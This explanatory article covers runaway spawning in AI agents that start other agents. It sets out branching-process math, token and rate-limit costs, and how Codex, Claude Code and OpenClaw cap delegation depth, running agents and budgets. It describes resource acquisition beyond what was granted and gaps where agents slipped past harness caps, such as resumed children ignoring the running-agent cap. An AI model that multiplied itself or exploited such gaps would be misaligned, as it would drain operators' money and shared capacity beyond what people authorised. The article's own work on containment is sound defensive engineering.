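# Runaway spawning, recursion depth and resource budgets in self-delegating agents

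## How agents that delegate to other agents can multiply without end

Runaway spawning is the uncontrolled multiplication of AI agents that can start other agents. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so it can search, edit a file, read the result and choose its next step. One of the tools may start another agent, often a copy of the first, and give it part of the work. If the new agent has the same tool, it can start more agents, which can start others in turn. Usually the growth ends after a step or two because the work runs out. It becomes runaway when the task doesn't need the extra agents and nothing in the agents' own behaviour stops the growth. The number of agents and the bill then rise until something external stops them, such as a software limit or an empty account.

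Builders usually combine several methods to limit this growth. They cap the depth of delegation and the number of agents, divide a budget (a fixed amount of tokens, money, calls or time) among the agents, or teach models to judge when delegation is worthwhile. People disagree about which of these methods a builder can rely on. Much of the disagreement concerns the difference between a hard limit, which software outside the model enforces, and a soft limit, which exists only as an instruction to the model. Some researchers treat the growth as a case of resource acquisition, in which an agent gains computing power, money, access or copies of itself beyond what anyone granted it.

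### One delegation, step by step

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Its context window has to hold the instructions, the conversation, and every file and tool result so far. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and providers charge by the token. In *Subagents*, the programmer Simon Willison puts the usual limit at around 1,000,000 tokens and adds that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. An agent that reads forty files to find one function has filled much of that space with text it will never need again.

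Delegation is a way around the shortage. Willison, for example, asked Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, to change how his website highlights edits to a chapter. Before changing anything, the agent started a second agent to find the code behind that view. It told the second agent to look for templates, Python, JavaScript and style sheets, and gave it directories to search and keywords to try. The second agent searched for a few seconds and returned a summary that named the file and line numbers, so none of the searching entered the first agent's context.

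The agent that delegates is the parent, the agent it starts is the child (many products call it a subagent), and starting one is spawning. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that runs its tool calls, starts other agents and enforces limits. In Claude Code, the parent model writes a tool call that contains a task message. The harness then opens a new context window and fills it mainly with the child's standing instructions, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository's state and the task message. As Anthropic explains, an ordinary child gets none of the parent's conversation, so the task message must include any file path or error message the child needs. The harness runs the child in its own loop. When the child finishes, only its final report enters the parent's context. The parent can wait for that report or keep working and receive it later.

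A harness can also copy the parent's whole conversation into the child's window. Anthropic calls such a child a fork. The parent then doesn't have to explain the background, but each copy uses tokens, so the total grows with the number of children.

Builders delegate for speed as well as for a clean context. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five children at once, each of which researches a different part of the question. Together with parallel tool calls inside each child, this cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex queries. In one test, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent that divided the list among children found them, while a single agent that searched company by company did not.

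If a parent agent starts five children that only report back and stop, there are six agents in total. Agents multiply when the children can also spawn agents, which many harnesses allow. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every child is a complete harness with the same tools and the same ability to spawn as its parent, so a child that meets a complicated item can write a script that starts grandchildren. The first agent and all its descendants form a delegation tree. An agent's depth is the number of delegation steps between it and the first agent, which is at depth 0. An agent's fan-out is the number of children it starts.

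The program's code doesn't have to determine the shape of this tree. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that support spawning. In one of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI, the model decides when to start a child agent, what to assign it and when to collect the result. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), which trains models to delegate, also leaves the number of children and the content of their tasks to the model. A user therefore can't tell from the software how many agents will work on a single request. Anthropic tells developers that "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents".

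### The comparison with a fork bomb

Programmers have known a simpler version of the problem since at least 1969. A fork bomb is a program that does nothing except start copies of itself. On Unix-like systems it calls fork, a system call that duplicates the running program. Each copy resumes at the same point in an endless loop and calls fork again. One process becomes two, two become four, and twenty rounds would make 1,048,576. Normally the machine fails before then, because the copies take up processor time and fill the operating system's table of processes until nothing else can start. Operating systems now cap the number of processes a user may own.

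Self-delegating agents resemble a fork bomb in one respect, since each new copy carries the rule for making more copies. No single process in a fork bomb does anything unusual, and killing one leaves the rest running. A delegation tree in which every agent follows an instruction to delegate has the same structure.

Unlike a fork bomb, which keeps spawning regardless, an agent reads its task and can do the work itself. The agents in *Quine* (2026) run as operating-system processes and spawn through their own fork command. In one exploratory run, an agent had to search 1,000 files in eight turns, too few to open them one by one. It used the first turn to examine the layout of the collection and the second to start ten children, each with a separate sector to search. Some of those children started 25 more agents in total, and the spawning stopped there, with 36 agents at three levels.

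Runaway agents also differ from a fork bomb in cost. A process costs almost nothing, so a fork bomb does its harm by exhausting one machine, and a restart repairs it. Each agent sends requests to a model billed by the token, so runaway agents use up money or the account's share of the provider's capacity. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so a few hundred more agents don't noticeably slow the user's machine, and the user doesn't get that warning.

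### How fast a tree grows

Suppose every agent starts exactly $b$ children, down to depth $D$, where spawning stops. There is one agent at depth 0, $b$ at depth 1, $b^2$ at depth 2, and so on. The total is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^D = \frac{b^{D+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

| Children per agent | Total at depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 364 |
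| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 |

If each agent spawns three children, the tree has 40 agents at depth 3 and 364 at depth 5. The last generation accounts for 243 of those 364, or about two thirds. Anyone who waits for the count to look alarming will see most of the growth arrive at once.

When $b = 1$, the formula doesn't work because it divides zero by zero. Each agent except the last has one child, so the agents form a chain with a total of $D + 1$. Chains grow slowly, but without a depth limit they can still grow forever.

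Real trees are uneven. In the *Quine* run the first agent had ten children and those ten averaged two and a half each. A better model for this is the branching process, which mathematicians developed for surnames and use for bacteria and for neutrons in a reactor. Each agent starts a random number of children, with an average of $m$. The expected number of agents at depth $k$ is then $m^k$, and if $m$ is below 1 the expected total over all depths is

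$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

At $m = 0.5$ the expected tree has two agents. At $m = 0.9$ it has ten, and at $m = 0.99$ it has a hundred. From $m = 1$ upwards the expectation is infinite. The curve is very flat for most of its length and then very steep, so a small rise in the readiness to delegate can do nothing visible or can multiply the bill by ten, depending on where it starts. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, applies this mathematics to recursive agents and gets the same formula and the same threshold at 1. (Wang's rate counts only the children that receive authority to take irreversible actions, since the paper is about harm and not cost.)

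Wang warns that an actual tree may be much larger than its expected size. If the number of children per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with $m = 0.9$, the mean total is ten agents but the standard deviation is 30. About 56 percent of runs consist of one or two agents, and a few runs with hundreds of agents raise the mean to ten. A developer who tries the system a few times will probably see only small trees.

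Testing is also unreliable just above the threshold. With $m = 1.1$ and no outside limit, about 82 percent of trees die out because the first few agents happen to start few or no children. The other 18 percent never stop. Five test runs would all end normally about 38 percent of the time.

The model assumes that $m$ stays the same at every depth and that agents choose independently, but agents don't quite meet either assumption. If each child receives a smaller piece of the work than its parent had, $m$ should fall with depth and the tree should stop growing on its own. Recursive delegation relies on this, and it often happens. Children in a delegation tree also run on the same language model, frequently with the same standing instructions, so whatever makes one more likely to delegate has the same effect on its siblings. This makes extreme trees more likely than the Poisson figures suggest.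 The value of $m$ also depends on the language model as well as the harness. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than its earlier models, so a developer could raise $m$ by changing only the model.

### What sets the growth off

Agents can produce a high $m$ just by following an instruction that their children inherit. Suppose a user writes "split the work among subagents wherever you can" into a project's instruction file. This is harmless if only the first agent reads it, but Claude Code also loads project instruction files into most children, so a child that can spawn gets the same instruction as its parent. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide to delegation in Codex, warns that with deeper nesting, broad instructions to delegate can turn into "repeated fan-out", which increases token use, delay and load on the local machine.

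An agent can also pass on its whole task. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes an agent that does this by giving a child an identical prompt. The child has the same model and prompt as its parent, so it is likely to make the same choice. The result is an endless chain of agents, none of which does any work. In the branching model, this is $m = 1$ with no randomness, the only case at the threshold that never dies out. If the agent hands the full task to two children, perhaps to compare their answers, the chain becomes a tree that doubles at each level. By contrast, Ehrlich and Blackman saw no endless recursion when agents spawned one child per item in a list, and they suggest that this is because each level works on a strictly smaller unit.

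Agents can multiply because of the material they work on, even when no general instruction tells them to delegate. Anthropic's documentation recommends nested children for a reviewer that starts one verifier for each finding. Nobody knows beforehand how many verifiers that will be, and depending on the state of the file there may be none or eighty. If a verifier comes across other faults and treats them as findings too, the tree grows another level. Open-ended research can grow in the same way, since most sources lead to further sources. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent reads what its children return and can start more of them if it judges that the question needs more research. An agent held to a strict standard of completeness has no natural stopping point when its subject is inexhaustible.

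A single agent can also fail to stop, which is a different fault from runaway spawning. Some of Anthropic's early research agents searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. A cap on the number of turns ends this kind of loop, but it does little against a tree of agents, because each child starts with a fresh count. With a cap of 20 turns per agent, a tree of 364 agents can take 7,280 turns. Other early agents started 50 children for simple queries, which was wasteful, but that kind of waste ends unless the children also start children.

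### What each copy costs

Delegation uses many tokens even when it works as intended. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Some of the extra tokens go to useful work, and others go to startup, because each child agent must process its standing instructions, the project files and the task message before it can begin.

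Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. When a request opens with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses the stored computation for that text and charges less for it. The match has to start at the first token. *Spine* (2026), a paper on how coding agents divide their work, cites evidence that ordinary caching fails when shared content follows different openings, so agents process the same material again. For example, if two children's prompts open with different roles followed by the same long document, the provider charges the full price for the document both times. Splitting the work more finely adds agents and messages between them, which increases this repetition. The children's reports also take up space in the parent's context. Forty reports of 5,000 tokens each add 200,000 tokens, roughly the space that delegation was meant to save.

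A fork avoids the caching problem because it begins with the same text as its parent. Anthropic says that a fork therefore costs less than a fresh child when the task needs the same context. This is true when a fresh child would have to reread everything, but not when the child needs little of the conversation, because a fork carries all of it.

A user on OpenAI's forum seems to have run into this second case. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* compares two machines with matching set-ups. One started 360 children from an old session with a long history, and it used 2.6 times as many tokens as the other, which started 352 from a new session. Another user had Codex examine its own source code and traced the difference to a default that copies the parent's retained conversation into each child. This was an informal comparison of two people's overnight runs, and OpenAI did not confirm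 the explanation in the thread, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

Suppose an agent whose conversation is already 150,000 tokens long delegates a code audit. Each agent spawns three children until the tree reaches depth 5, which makes 364 agents, 363 of them children. Each child needs 20,000 tokens of start-up context and makes 20 requests, each of which resends the child's whole context. Assume input costs $5 per million tokens, or $0.50 per million for cached tokens.

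A fresh child's start-up context is billed once at the full price and 19 times at the cached price, about 29 cents in total. For 363 children that comes to $105, before counting anything they read or write. If each child also carries the parent's conversation, it sends 170,000 tokens with every request. Even if the cache covers all of them, each child costs $1.70 and the tree costs $617. Caching lowers the price per token, but copying the conversation adds more tokens than the discount can offset. The gap could be wider in a real tree, because a grandchild would also inherit what its parent had added to the conversation.

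A cost of 617 dollars is minor for a large firm but could end a small firm's access for the month. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a monthly spending cap of 500 dollars for the lowest of its three main usage tiers. An organization that reaches the cap gets no further answers until the next month begins, unless it obtains a higher limit.

### Many agents on one allowance

A tree of agents can use up its rate limits as well as its money. Rate limits are caps that providers set on the requests or tokens an account may use per minute. OpenAI applies them to each organization and each project within it, not to each user, and Anthropic also sets its limits by organization. Child agents don't raise these limits, so ten agents share what one agent had, along with the firm's other staff and any product it runs on the same account.

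Suppose the account in the invented example has the limits Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same low tier: 4,000 requests and 2,000,000 uncached input tokens a minute. The tree's last generation of 243 agents starts within one minute, all with fresh contexts. Their opening requests alone need 4,860,000 tokens. If nobody else is using the account, about 100 requests get through and 143 are refused. A colleague who asks the same model a short question in that minute may be refused too.

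A fork's copied conversation would add to the bill but not count towards Anthropic's input limit, because the limit excludes tokens read from the cache. The input to an agent that starts fresh would count towards it.

The limits can also block a tree of agents that stays under its per-minute quota. Anthropic notes that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is well below 60. OpenAI can refuse requests because traffic rose too quickly. Its rule of thumb is that an account already using a million input tokens a minute should increase its traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. In a tree with a fan-out of three, the number of agents triples at each level, and a level may take only a minute or two.

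A program whose request is refused usually retries, which is sensible for one program but harmful when hundreds do it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, gives an example. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later on top of the normal traffic, so it then receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The next second it rejects 300. The overload keeps growing, and a falling share of the server's effort goes to useful work. Retries also cause trouble for an account at its rate limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* states that unsuccessful requests count towards the per-minute limit, and that continuously resending the same request can prolong the problem.

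When several layers of software each retry failed requests, the number of attempts multiplies. In Google's example, three layers each make up to four attempts, so one user click can cause 64 attempts on an overloaded database. An agent system can easily have three such layers: the provider's client library resends the request, the harness tries again when the library gives up, and the parent starts a new child when the harness reports a failure. If each layer makes four attempts, the 143 refused agents in the invented example could send up to 9,152 requests, more than twice the account's per-minute limit. The standard fix is to limit the number of attempts and wait longer after each failure, with a random delay so that the agents don't all retry at once.

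Retries at the outermost layer need particular care because each one can start a new agent. When a rate limit ends a child's run in Claude Code, the parent receives notice of the failure and any text the child had produced. It may then accept the partial result, resume the child or start a replacement, which repeats the start-up work. If the failed child had already started children of its own, the replacement may well start them again. This can push a tree over the threshold. With $m = 0.9$, the expected total is ten agents. If one child in five fails late in its run, and parents replace each failure until one succeeds, each needed child takes 1.25 starts on average. This raises $m$ to 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, which makes the expected total infinite even though agents delegate no more tasks than before.

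A rate limit restricts how fast a tree of agents grows but doesn't limit its final size. Anthropic refills the allowance continuously, and as it refills, the waiting agents resume and start their children. A concurrency cap, which limits how many agents run at the same moment, doesn't limit the total either, because another agent may start whenever one finishes. Only a total cap, which counts every agent started over the whole run, limits the size of the tree.

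## The case for limiting depth and the number of running agents

A harness can stop a delegation tree from growing without interpreting the task. It can count agents and block new ones once the count reaches a limit that a person set beforehand. The limit can apply to the depth of the tree, the number of agents running at once, or the total number started.

The argument for limiting depth and the number of running agents is that agents in the same tree tend to make the same mistakes about when to delegate. Limits enforced by the harness still work when the agents' judgement fails, while an instruction to delegate less depends on that judgement. The limits also still apply if a developer switches to a model that delegates more readily. Anyone can read them in a settings file and work out what they allow before spending anything.

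### Process limits in operating systems

Operating systems have contained fork bombs for decades by limiting how many processes each user can have. When a program calls fork, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the user has reached the limit. If so, it returns an error and creates nothing. Under a limit of 500, a fork bomb grows to 500 processes almost at once and stays there, with every copy still calling fork and getting an error. The machine may be slow because 500 loops compete for the processor, but other users can still start programs. Linux doesn't apply the limit to the administrator, who can log in and kill the copies.

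The Linux pids controller, available since 2015, limits the number of processes per group instead of per user. An administrator puts a program in a group and sets the group's maximum. Any process the program starts joins the same group and counts towards the maximum of that group and of every larger group that contains it. A fork bomb can then reach only its own group's maximum, even if the same user runs programs in other groups. On recent kernels, the administrator can kill everything in the group with one command. The controller checks the maximum only when a process is created, so an administrator can still exceed it by moving running processes into a full group.

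Both limits apply to the number of processes that exist at one moment. A program that starts a copy of itself and then exits never has more than two processes, and it can keep doing this until someone shuts the machine down. This does little harm with ordinary processes, but each short-lived agent adds to the bill.

Neither limit is based on depth. The idea of limiting depth comes from programming languages, which stop a function that keeps calling itself. Python's default limit is 1,000 nested calls, and a program that reaches it usually lacks a condition for stopping.

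### How a harness enforces a depth limit

The depth check needs very little code. OpenAI introduced it to Codex in a change called *feat: cap number of agents*. The harness records each child's depth and its parent's identifier. When an agent calls the spawning tool, the harness adds one to that agent's depth. If the result exceeds the maximum, the harness starts nothing and returns an error to the model as the tool's result. Otherwise it starts the child and records the new depth. The model never supplies the depth, so a confused or badly worded prompt can't change it.

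Codex also disables the delegation feature in a child that is already at the limit, so the model there has no spawning tool to call. If a call arrives anyway, Codex still returns the error. The original error message was only that the agent had reached the maximum depth. *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, a later change that turned the fixed limit into a setting, replaced it with "Agent depth limit reached. Solve the task yourself." The new wording gives the model an alternative, which should make repeated attempts less likely.

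Claude Code withholds its spawning tool in the same way, except from forks, which start with a copy of the parent's conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a fork at the limit still has the tool in its list but gets an error when it calls it. The tool probably stays in the list to preserve the prompt cache, because the list is part of the opening text that a fork shares with its parent, and removing a tool would break the match.

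A depth limit greatly reduces expected growth. If agents start an average of 1.1 children each, the expected size of the tree is infinite without a limit, but only 4.6 agents if spawning stops at depth 3. With the same limit, a chain of agents that each pass on the whole task ends after four, and the last one has to do the work. But a depth limit doesn't restrict how many children each agent starts. Even with a limit of 1, the first agent could start five thousand, so harnesses also limit the number of agents.

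A hard limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it works only if programmers have applied it to every route by which an agent can start. In the first version of Codex's limit, an agent started by the review feature counted as depth 0, so the depth check alone would have let it start a child. Claude Code had a larger gap. When Anthropic first allowed nesting in June 2026, its five-level limit applied to background children, which run while the parent keeps working, but not to foreground children, which the parent waits for and which could form chains of any length. Anthropic had fixed the fault by 18 June, according to release notes reprinted by Matins (2026), a site of news briefs.

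### Slots, and how waiting parents can block their children

A harness limits how many agents run at once by reserving one of a fixed number of slots before it starts each child. If it instead checked the count, started the child and only then updated the count, two parents could both read 19 out of 20, each start a child and exceed the cap. Codex avoids this by reserving the slot first, using a counter designed for simultaneous access. The harness releases the slot if the child fails to start, or otherwise when the child ends.

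A crash can leave a slot occupied by a child that no longer exists. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run many agents, a child with no recorded end stops counting toward the cap on running agents after two hours, or after its own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer (*Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*). This rule applies only if the harness can't verify that the child is still running. Releasing the slot much sooner could let the real number of agents exceed the cap. If OpenClaw never released it, each crash would permanently reduce the number of agents that could run.

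A cap on running agents can also cause deadlock, a state in which every member of a group waits for something that another member holds. Suppose a harness allows eight children to run at once across the whole tree and queues the rest. The first agent starts eight reviewers. Each reviewer finds a fault, asks for a verifier to check it, and waits for the answer. The eight verifiers join the queue, but none can start because the waiting reviewers hold all eight slots. The reviewers can't finish without the verifiers' answers, so the whole tree stops.

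Deadlocks of this kind are easy to miss in testing. If only seven of the eight reviewers find a fault, the eighth finishes and frees a slot, and the verifiers run in that slot one at a time, so the run is slow but completes. A deadlocked tree uses little compute while it waits, because waiting agents send no requests to the model. But if a timeout ends the reviewers and the first agent starts eight replacements, they repeat all the start-up work and can then get stuck in the same way.

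One remedy is to refuse a new child agent instead of queuing it. In Claude Code, when 20 children are running, an attempt to start another fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. The parent still has its own slot and tools, so it can do the checking itself. The cap is a hard limit, but the model could ignore the instruction. Retrying would start no extra agents, but each failed attempt would use tokens.

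Another remedy is for a parent to give up its slot while it waits for its children and take one again when they have reported. Every occupied slot then belongs to an agent that can make progress. The tree may contain many paused parents, but they use no tokens until they resume.

OpenClaw queues children above its running limit but gives every parent a separate set of slots. A verifier therefore never needs a slot that its own reviewer or the reviewer's siblings occupy. The agents at the bottom of the tree can always finish, which lets their parents finish. The disadvantage is that the number of slots grows with the number of parents.

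By default, Codex avoids the problem because it doesn't let a child spawn children, so no agent occupying a child's slot ever waits for another slot.

### Current settings and how they changed

Codex originally had no default cap on the number of agents. *feat: cap number of agents* introduced a maximum depth of 1 and a cap of 12 agents. Although the cap is described there as a total, it limits how many agent threads can be open at once, so a long run could start many more than 12. By the time OpenAI made the depth configurable, the default cap had fallen to six.

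OpenAI's June 2026 documentation gives the same defaults, depth 1 and six open threads. OpenAI recommends keeping depth 1 unless the user specifically needs recursive delegation, because of the risk of repeated fan-out. It also notes that the cap on open threads doesn't remove the cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion. OpenAI thus treats limiting depth as more important than limiting the number of agents running at once.

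Anthropic has changed Claude Code's defaults more often. Its changelog records five changes in about two months, and the August values still applied in November 2026.

| In force from | Maximum depth | Running at once | Started in one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10 June 2026 | 1 | no cap | no cap |
| 10 June | 5 | no cap | no cap |
| 17 July | 5 | no cap | 200 |
| 21 July | 1 | 20 | 200 |
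| 24 July | 3 | 20 | 200 |
| 7 August | 3 | 20 | no cap |

Before June, a child agent in Claude Code couldn't start children of its own. The old documentation said this "prevents infinite nesting", according to *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a guide from Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for the product. The guide also quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, announcing the new limit as "Capped at depth=5 to start". Nesting was meant to keep the parent's context clean, and Anthropic said the five-level limit was "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

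The five-level limit evidently didn't prevent every problem, since Anthropic added two more limits in July. The first was a cap of 200 agents per session, meant to "stop runaway delegation loops" according to the changelog. Users could reset the count by clearing the conversation. Four days later, Anthropic capped the number of agents running at once at 20, so that a single message couldn't start an unlimited number of background agents.

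Anthropic also turned nesting off by default on 21 July. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, classed this as a breaking change for anyone who used several levels. Three days later, Anthropic turned nesting back on with a depth of 3. It gave no reason for either decision in the changelog. The same release introduced Claude Opus 5, but the entry doesn't link the model to the new depth.

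Anthropic did explain that it dropped the cap of 200 so that long-running sessions would no longer refuse new agents. None of these entries cites a measurement to support 5, 3, 20 or 200. The sequence looks like trial and error, which is a reasonable way to find a default but doesn't show that any of the numbers is right.

The cap of 20 also has several documented exemptions. Claude Code doesn't enforce it in sessions that use ultracode, a mode that Anthropic documents alongside the effort settings. A fork that the user starts with a command counts toward the cap, but the cap never blocks it. Agents in workflows (scripts that can run tens or hundreds of agents) and members of agent teams have separate limits. By default, Claude Code aims for fewer than 15 agents in a workflow, but Anthropic describes this as a guideline, not an enforced cap.

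Resumed agents are the exemption most relevant to runaway spawning. When an agent messages a finished child, the child starts running again with its old conversation. It takes a slot, but the harness doesn't check whether one is free. A session with 20 running children and 30 finished ones that it can resume could in principle have 50 running at once. A user has to choose ultracode or type the command for a fork, but a model can resume an agent on its own initiative. The Linux pids controller has a similar gap because it checks new processes but not those that an administrator moves in. Codex does check resumed agents, but against its depth limit.

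### What a cap counts

The same cap can allow very different numbers of agents, depending on whether it applies to the whole tree or to each parent. If a harness allows eight running children across the whole tree, at most eight agents can run below the root. If it allows eight for each parent, the root can have eight children and each child can have eight more, which makes 8 + 64 = 72 agents below the root, and a third layer would add 512.

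OpenClaw uses the per-parent method. As of October 2026, it runs up to eight ordinary children at once for each session that spawns them, and a child that becomes a parent gets a separate allowance. Another setting limits each session to five active children by default, so two layers can reach 5 + 25 = 30 children. Reaching 72 (8 + 64) requires raising that setting to eight or more.

OpenClaw also allows nesting to depth 5 by default. If every agent above the deepest level had five active children, the first agent would have 3,905 descendants, all within the limits. Few real tasks would produce such a tree, but a structural limit should hold even in cases its designers consider unlikely. OpenClaw lists this gap among its limitations, noting that all the children share the resources of one process and that the caps don't restrict the total number running in it.

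Counting per parent removes the deadlock and prevents one busy session from taking slots that another session needs. With one shared cap of eight, a parent that starts eight long jobs leaves no slots for the rest of the tree. A harness could combine the two limits, as Linux does with nested groups, by giving each parent its own allowance and also counting every child towards a maximum for the tree. At that maximum, the harness would have to refuse new children or let waiting parents release their slots, since otherwise the deadlock could return.

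Claude Code's cap on running agents applies per session, so a user with three sessions open can have 60 running children. An administrator who wants to protect the organization's rate limits therefore needs to know both the cap and how many sessions people open.

Within a single session, a shared cap makes the load on the account much easier to predict. In the hypothetical code audit, the first requests from the last generation of agents needed more than twice the account's per-minute token allowance. Twenty agents with the same start-up context need 400,000 tokens, a fifth of that allowance.

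The harness records each child's parent to enforce these limits, and it can use the same records to stop a whole branch. In OpenClaw, explicitly stopping a parent's run also cancels its children and all their descendants. But if the parent finishes or times out, its children keep running, so spending may continue after the parent has ended.

### Whether a fixed depth blocks useful work

Some work divides naturally into several levels. *Claude Code Nested Subagents* gives the example of a change to a database schema or a contract between programs. One agent examines each affected document, then starts others to trace the second- and third-order effects. Nobody knows beforehand how far those effects reach, so any fixed depth limit may stop the search too early. Counting levels also doesn't show whether a tree is deep because the problem requires it or because each agent passes on its whole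 task.

The usual reply is that a person can change the limit. A user of Codex or Claude Code can raise the default depth with one setting. OpenClaw accepts values from 1 to 5, so its users can only lower the default. Where the limit can be raised, a team can keep it strict for everyday work and relax it for a task that needs more. This works less well when the need appears only after the run has begun. Raising the limit also gives the greater depth to every agent in that run, including any that delegate badly.

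A limit can work even if nobody foresees the shape of the task. Reaching it stops the tree of agents from growing but doesn't make the task fail, because an agent at the limit still has its other tools and can do the work it would have delegated. In Claude Code, it then returns one summary to its parent, as it would have after delegating.

An agent that can't delegate loses the clean context that made delegation attractive. Suppose a reviewer at the limit has ten findings, and checking each one means reading 15,000 tokens of code. Without verifiers, the reviewer takes in 150,000 tokens instead of ten short answers, which it can probably manage. With 80 findings it would need 1,200,000 tokens, more than a typical context window holds. Claude Code would summarize earlier material to make room, and could lose details the reviewer needs. The checks would also take longer, since one agent would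 do them all instead of many working in parallel. Withholding the delegation tool produces no error, so the user may never find out that the limit affected the result.

A developer can often avoid this by making the tree wider instead of deeper. The reviewer returns its list of findings, and the first agent starts a verifier for each one, so no agent is deeper than 1. Anthropic's old documentation recommended a version of this, telling users who needed nested delegation to chain children from the main conversation. But the first agent must then hold all the findings and answers in its own context, which may be too much for a large job.

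These replies are strong enough to justify a low default limit. A limit that is too low usually makes a task slower or a little worse, and the user can raise it and try again, whereas one that is too high can cost a lot of money before anyone notices. But this comparison assumes extra depth brings only modest benefits. If deeper trees produced much better work, a low default would make the results of every run significantly worse.

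### How a tree can spend without limit inside the caps

Suppose a user tells an agent to keep reviewing a program until the reviewers find nothing wrong. The agent starts 20 reviewers, fixes what they report, and starts 20 more to check the result. Strict reviewers can nearly always find something, so the process may never end. A depth limit of 1 and a limit of 20 children running at once wouldn't stop it, because it never exceeds either. Running out of context won't necessarily stop the first agent either, since Claude Code can summarize a long conversation and continue.

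If the 20 slots stay full and each child takes five minutes, the harness starts 240 children an hour. Start-up context for a fresh child costs 29 cents in the invented audit, so the loop would cost about $70 an hour, or $1,670 a day, not counting anything the children read or write. It would exceed the $105 cost of the 364-agent tree in about an hour and a half.

The cap still helps here because it turns exponential growth into growth at a steady rate. Suppose every agent starts three children and each level takes two minutes. Without a cap, the newest level would contain 59,049 agents after 20 minutes. With 20 slots and five-minute children, the harness would have started about 80 agents in that time. Someone who checks the account hourly can catch a loop that costs $70 an hour, but the same loop could cost more than $3,000 if it ran unattended over a weekend.

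Legitimate work can look the same from the outside. Codex has an experimental tool that reads a spreadsheet and starts one agent for each row. With 1,000 rows and a limit of six open threads, it starts 1,000 agents, six at a time. If each agent used the full default time limit of 30 minutes, the job would take more than three days. A concurrency cap affects this job and an endless review loop in the same way, because each runs only a few agents at a time, all at depth 1.

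A cap on the total number of children started would stop the loop. Claude Code had one for three weeks, and OpenClaw has one for Swarm, a mode that runs a group of children on a separate set of slots. By default, a Swarm group can run 32 children at once and start 200 in total. A total cap suits a batch of known size, but an interactive session that lasts for days may start 200 useful children, and the cap would then block legitimate work. This appears to have happened in Claude Code, given Anthropic's published reason for removing the cap.

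A total cap also limits spending only very roughly. In the invented audit, the start-up context for 200 fresh children would cost $58, while 200 that each carried a copy of the parent's long conversation would cost $340. The cap also counts a child that reads a single file the same as one that works for an hour. A limit on tokens or money would track spending directly. Claude Code offers an optional dollar limit, and Anthropic notes that since July, reaching it has also stopped background children and prevented new ones from starting.

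## The case for budgets divided among parent and child agents

The argument for budgets starts from the fact that a person would willingly pay different amounts for an endless review loop and a useful 1,000-row spreadsheet job. A person sets the total tokens or money a run may use, and the harness enforces that limit across the whole delegation tree. The agents can build a deep tree or a wide one within that limit. If the review loop costs $70 an hour, a $50 budget ends it after about 43 minutes, even if nobody is watching.

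A divided budget limits the whole tree only if each child's tokens come out of its parent's budget. If every child got a new 100,000 tokens, the tree's total would have no limit even though each agent's did, just as a cap on turns per agent doesn't limit the tree's total turns.

### Why conservation limits the whole tree

A budget is conserved when an agent's own use plus everything it grants to its children never exceeds the budget it received. If agent $a$ receives a budget $B_a$ and uses $u_a$ itself, the rule is

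$$u_a + \sum_{k} B_k \le B_a,$$

where the sum runs over the children of $a$. The harness can check this for one parent at a time, without looking at the rest of the tree.

The rule still limits the whole tree. Let $T_a$ be the total use of agent $a$ and all its descendants. An agent without children has $T_a = u_a$, so the rule gives $T_a \le B_a$ directly. Now take a parent whose children all stay within their budgets in this sense, so that $T_k \le B_k$ for each child. Then

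$$T_a = u_a + \sum_k T_k \le u_a + \sum_k B_k \le B_a.$$

Repeating this step from the bottom of the tree up to the first agent shows that the whole tree uses no more than that agent received, whatever the tree's depth or fan-out.

The same result limits the number of agents. If every agent uses at least $c$ tokens to start, a tree of $n$ agents uses at least $nc$ tokens. The tree can't use more than $B$ tokens, so it has at most $B/c$ agents. With a budget of 2,000,000 tokens and 20,000 tokens to start each agent, the limit is 100 agents, including the first. The 364-agent tree in the invented code audit would need 7,280,000 tokens for start-up alone, so it couldn't form.

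The rule has to count the tokens an agent uses itself as well as those it grants to its children. If the harness checked only that the children's budgets added up to no more than the parent's, an agent with 100,000 tokens could grant all of them to a child and still use 100,000 itself. The child could then do the same. A chain of ten agents could use 1,000,000 tokens, and the total would grow without limit as the chain got longer.

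A conserved budget also affects the shape of the tree. Suppose the first agent has 2,000,000 tokens, and every agent uses 20,000 to start up and splits the rest equally among three children. The children receive 660,000 tokens each, the grandchildren about 213,000, and the next generation about 64,000. Those agents can't start three children each, because every child would get less than 15,000 tokens, which is too few to start up. Growth stops at depth 3 with 40 agents, even though nobody set a depth limit.

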